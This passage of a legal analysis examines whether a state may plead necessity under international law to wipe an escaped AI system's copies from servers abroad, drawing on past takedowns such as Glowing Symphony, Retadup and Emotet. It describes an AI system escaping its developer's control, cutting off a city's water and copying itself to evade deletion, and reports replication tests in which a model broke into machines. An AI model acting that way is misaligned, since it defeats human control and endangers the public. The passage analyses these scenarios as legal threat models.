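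Many of the states that could still plead necessity would lack the tools to act on it, like Norway in Lahmann's pipeline scenario, and they might well ask the United States for help. The bar in Article 25 applies to the state that invokes necessity, so an American contribution to the danger would not defeat A's plea. If necessity is a justification rather than an excuse, the United States might then be able to help A carry out an operation that the United States could not lawfully carry out for itself. B could reasonably question whether the operation was really A's.

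The bar is harshest when the home state's own people are in danger. Suppose an American system had completely escaped its developer's control and was cutting off water in an American city from machines in B, and nobody in B was answering. If the United States had contributed substantially to the situation, it could not plead necessity, even though the residents had done nothing to deserve losing their water. It would very likely wipe the machines anyway and owe B full reparation.

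Under Article 25, a state that contributed substantially to the danger cannot plead necessity at all. A gentler rule would let that state act but always require it to pay compensation. This would protect the city and compensate B, but it would also make it cheaper for rich countries to leave their AI companies unregulated.

Some AI systems will not have a single home state. In the replication tests of 2026, an American model broke into machines and installed a Chinese company's downloadable weights on them. If that happened outside a laboratory and the copies then threatened a third country, American and Chinese officials could each argue that the other country's company had supplied the decisive part.

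## What states have done on servers in countries not at fault

Several governments have said they accept the plea of necessity in cyberspace, but customary law also depends on what states do. State A would want to show that states have altered machines in innocent countries before and that other states accepted it. There is no public record of a government doing this to an AI system. The closest cases involve terrorist propaganda and criminal malware.

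### Islamic State's propaganda servers

In November 2016 the US military's Cyber Command began deleting Islamic State's propaganda from servers in several countries. CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)* describes the method. The operators reportedly got in with phishing emails and identified ten core accounts and servers that the group used to distribute its material worldwide. They copied data, deleted content and locked the group's staff out, and later caused faults that looked like ordinary IT trouble.

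The Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria whose commercial hosting services might hold such material. Their governments were in much the same position as State B. *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017) describes a dispute in Washington about whether to tell those governments. The Secretary of State and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and national intelligence wanted to notify them, especially allies, to preserve relationships. The Secretary of Defense and two senior commanders replied that word could leak, which would warn Islamic State and let other adversaries discover what Cyber Command could do.

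The government eventually notified about 15 countries and acted in five or six. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* puts the action in about a third of the notified countries, which would mean that every host had some warning, but not necessarily that any was asked for consent. Nakashima does not report that any host agreed or protested.

The Pentagon argued that it did not need the host countries' permission because it already had authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet. That looks like a claim about American law, which cannot release the United States from its legal obligations to Germany. The United States was also fighting Islamic State at the time, so if its lawyers were relying on international law, their ground may well have been self-defence. Necessity would have been a poor fit. Cyber Command had planned to start at the end of September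 but waited until November, and after that delay the United States would struggle to show that propaganda videos were a grave and imminent peril.

Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, reports from declassified files that at least one agency formally refused to concur with the operation. Officials disagreed partly over sovereignty and partly because some wanted to keep collecting intelligence from the accounts rather than destroy them. One former official asked Nakashima to "think how we would react" if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning. Some officials evidently expected host states to object, whether or not they thought the law supported the objection.

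### Malware that removed itself

In 2019, French police dealt with far more machines without breaking into any of them. The Retadup worm had infected over 850,000 Windows computers, mostly in Latin America. Silicon UK's *French Cyber Police Takedown Paris-based Botnet* reports that more than 100 countries were affected. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the worm's operators used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and sometimes to spread ransomware.

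According to The Hacker News (2019), researchers at the antivirus company Avast found a flaw in how infected computers communicated with the worm's control server. The flaw let whoever controlled the server make the computers delete the malware without running any extra code on them. The server was in the Paris region, so Avast went to the French gendarmerie, which took it over in July and used it to make the infected computers delete the worm. The FBI helped, and the gendarmerie called the operation a "world first", according to Rappler.

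French police had authority over a server in France, but it is less clear that they could use that authority to change computers in Peru or Mexico. In September 2019, weeks after announcing the operation, France published its position that any unauthorised access to a country's systems violates that country's sovereignty. France could argue that the police never entered a foreign machine, because the infected computers contacted the server themselves. But the computers' owners had not agreed to receive a deletion command, even if they might have welcomed it. It is unclear whether France asked any of the other governments first, or how they reacted.

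The removal of Emotet in 2021 raised the same issue with more dangerous malware. Criminals had used Emotet to deliver other malicious programs, including the Ryuk ransomware. In January, police from eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Ukraine, took over its servers and redirected infected machines to police-controlled servers. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates national prosecutors, called this a "unique and new approach". Police then replaced the Emotet file with their own, which infected machines downloaded. The new file contained an instruction to uninstall Emotet on 25 April.

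SecurityWeek reported that roughly one million computers were affected. The uninstaller changed little on each one. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) notes that it stopped Emotet's services and removed the setting that started the malware automatically, but left other files alone, including any other malware Emotet had brought in.

Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, led the uninstallation, as a Europol spokesperson confirmed in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The United States knew about the replacement file, since an American affidavit records that foreign officers, "not FBI agents", put it on a server overseas, according to BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials*. The officers worked with the FBI and meant the file to reach computers in the United States and elsewhere. American knowledge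 and cooperation come close to consent for machines in the United States. There is no comparable evidence for countries outside the group of eight. Journalists who asked the BKA about the operation learned nothing more.

In a statement from the US Department of Justice, the FBI's director credited the bureau's "unique legal authorities" and its partnerships abroad. The reference to legal authorities, like the Pentagon's argument in 2016, concerns what American law allows an American agency to do. The timing also counts against necessity, because the police set an uninstaller to run three months later and so were probably not acting at the last moment to avert a grave peril.

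### The clean-ups of 2026

In June 2026, Dutch police took part in a clean-up that may have come closer to what State A wants to do. Criminals had hacked ordinary websites, such as those of restaurants and garages, to trick visitors into installing malware called SocGholish through a fake browser update. According to the Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*, officers removed malware and backdoors from the infected sites and informed the owners. The international operation cleaned 14,971 sites. The police seem to have changed the websites directly instead of sending a command through the criminals' control server.

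It is unclear how much of the clean-up Dutch officers did abroad. Dutch IT Channel's *Politie en OM slaan internationaal botnet SocGholish plat* reports that the cleaned sites were all over the world. But Security.NL's *Politie haalt SocGholish-botnet offline, zet bij opschonen hackbevoegheid in* reports that police used their statutory hacking power "in Nederland". That could mean that they entered only Dutch sites and left the rest to partners, or that Dutch law was the basis for the whole clean-up. The police announcement gives no breakdown by country and names no ground in international law.

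The partners had certainly agreed to work together. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) lists authorities from Germany, Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, and reports that Eurojust brought them together beforehand to plan the week of action. If Dutch officers did clean a site in Germany, they very likely had German agreement. A restaurant's website in a country outside the group would be more relevant to necessity, but the official accounts don't establish whether there was one.

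Such clean-ups are becoming routine. On 12 November the Dutch police announced in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that the Netherlands and its partners had disinfected another 681 websites, this time removing malware called Gootloader.

### How practice becomes custom

A practice becomes customary law only if it is reasonably widespread and consistent, and states follow it because they think the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Governments almost always receive a visiting president with a guard of honour, for example, but this is not customary law because nobody thinks the law requires it.

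A state's belief that the law permits its conduct matters even more for an exception such as necessity, because breaking a rule does not by itself create an exception to it. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice said that conduct that departs from a rule can help to change it if the acting state claims a new right or exception and other states share that view. The Court noted that the United States had defended its intervention on political grounds without claiming a new legal right to intervene, and held that it could not attribute to states legal views they had not put forward themselves.

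Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government's silence about an operation it did not know of is therefore not evidence of acceptance. Secrecy was an obstacle to inferring acceptance in the case of Islamic State's servers. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, describes how the orders for the operation were released, partly redacted, through freedom of information requests.

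### What silence could mean

If no host state protested against any of these operations, that would give A's case some support. But this is hard to verify, because governments often complain privately.

A's lawyers would argue that states tolerate harmless clean-up. The gendarmerie boasted about Retadup in public, and the news reached the countries with the most infections. Their governments have had seven years to object. States also had the chance to object to the Emotet operation, since Emotet was among the best-known malware in the world. The United States itself told about 15 governments about the American operation. Schmitt and Watts regard police cyber operations against companies abroad, without the host's consent, as clear violations of sovereignty, because policing is a function of government that belongs to the territorial state. They also count the unauthorised destruction of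 data as a violation, though they admit that this is a broad view. If they are right that the hosts had grounds to object, perhaps the hosts have stayed quiet year after year because they think the law permits such operations.

The opposing argument is that the silence has no legal meaning. A government is unlikely to have known which of its citizens' computers had Retadup, let alone when France cleaned them. Even once it knew, it had little reason to protest, because the French police had removed a virus from its citizens' computers for free. It might also have valued good relations with France or the FBI more than a point of principle.

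The acting states also did not give the hosts a legal claim to accept. France, Germany and the Netherlands have all recognised necessity in cyberspace, and Germany published its position in March 2021, a month before the BKA's uninstaller ran. Yet none of the three appears to have cited necessity for these operations. If a host thought about the law at all, it could have stayed silent for several reasons. It might have believed that such a small change did not violate its sovereignty, as New Zealand's position would allow. It might have been happy to approve the operation afterwards, which would be a waiver. Or it might have thought that necessity justified the operation.

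The International Law Commission counts the bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* in support of necessity, although Britain and the other governments also said nothing about the law. But everybody could see the oil coming, so necessity was an obvious justification. It is a less obvious justification for acting against a worm that mines cryptocurrency.

The sceptics have the better argument about necessity. Most of these operations would probably have failed the conditions of Article 25, because the danger was too slight or the authorities could have waited. If hosts tolerated them anyway, they were tolerating something a state can do without an emergency. The clean-ups could still help A if it deleted only the AI system's files and left everything else on the 300 machines untouched. A could then cite them as evidence that states don't regard this as a breach, or at least don't regard it as serious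 harm to the host. The clean-ups would not help A show that a grave peril excuses a more destructive wipe.

States' written positions are therefore still the best evidence that they accept necessity in cyberspace. To strengthen the plea, a state would have to act in a real emergency and openly invoke necessity, so that other governments could accept or reject that legal claim.

### How an AI system differs from malware

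Retadup deleted itself because it ran commands from whoever controlled its server. An AI system might ignore such a command, or notice that machines were disappearing and copy itself elsewhere before A had finished. Ordinary malware can't do this, though the people behind it do adapt. Nakashima reports that about a month into the campaign against Islamic State, American intelligence officers concluded that the group had restored its content or moved it to new servers. After the police action of June 2026, criminals kept setting up servers for StealC, a program that steals passwords, and police had taken down 102 of them by November. An AI system might adapt in minutes when a criminal group would take days, so an operation that works against malware could easily fail against an AI system.

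The copies in B may also have no control server to take over. Sality, a network of up to a million infected computers, had none, because the machines passed commands directly to one another. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Europol had supported work against it since 2017. On 31 August 2026 American authorities and their partners redirected the infected machines' traffic, which cut the machines off from the operator and the network. This is less useful against an AI system that can carry on without an operator. If each copy works independently, A has to enter every machine, which is more clearly an intrusion than answering a computer that contacts a server in Paris.

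A's wipe would also do more damage. The French command removed one program and the German file disabled another, whereas A proposes to erase everything on 300 machines. Governments that would tolerate the removal of a virus might object to the deletion of customers' data.

Police cooperation also makes these cases less comparable. Investigators from several countries planned the Emotet and SocGholish operations together, and the partners in the Sality case held weekly calls before they acted. Where a host state took part, it probably did not object because it had agreed, so its silence is not evidence of how it would treat a state that acted without asking. A has only hours and may not be able to arrange similar cooperation. But if B's police already work with A's in such a group, B will want to know why A did not use those contacts before wiping the machines.
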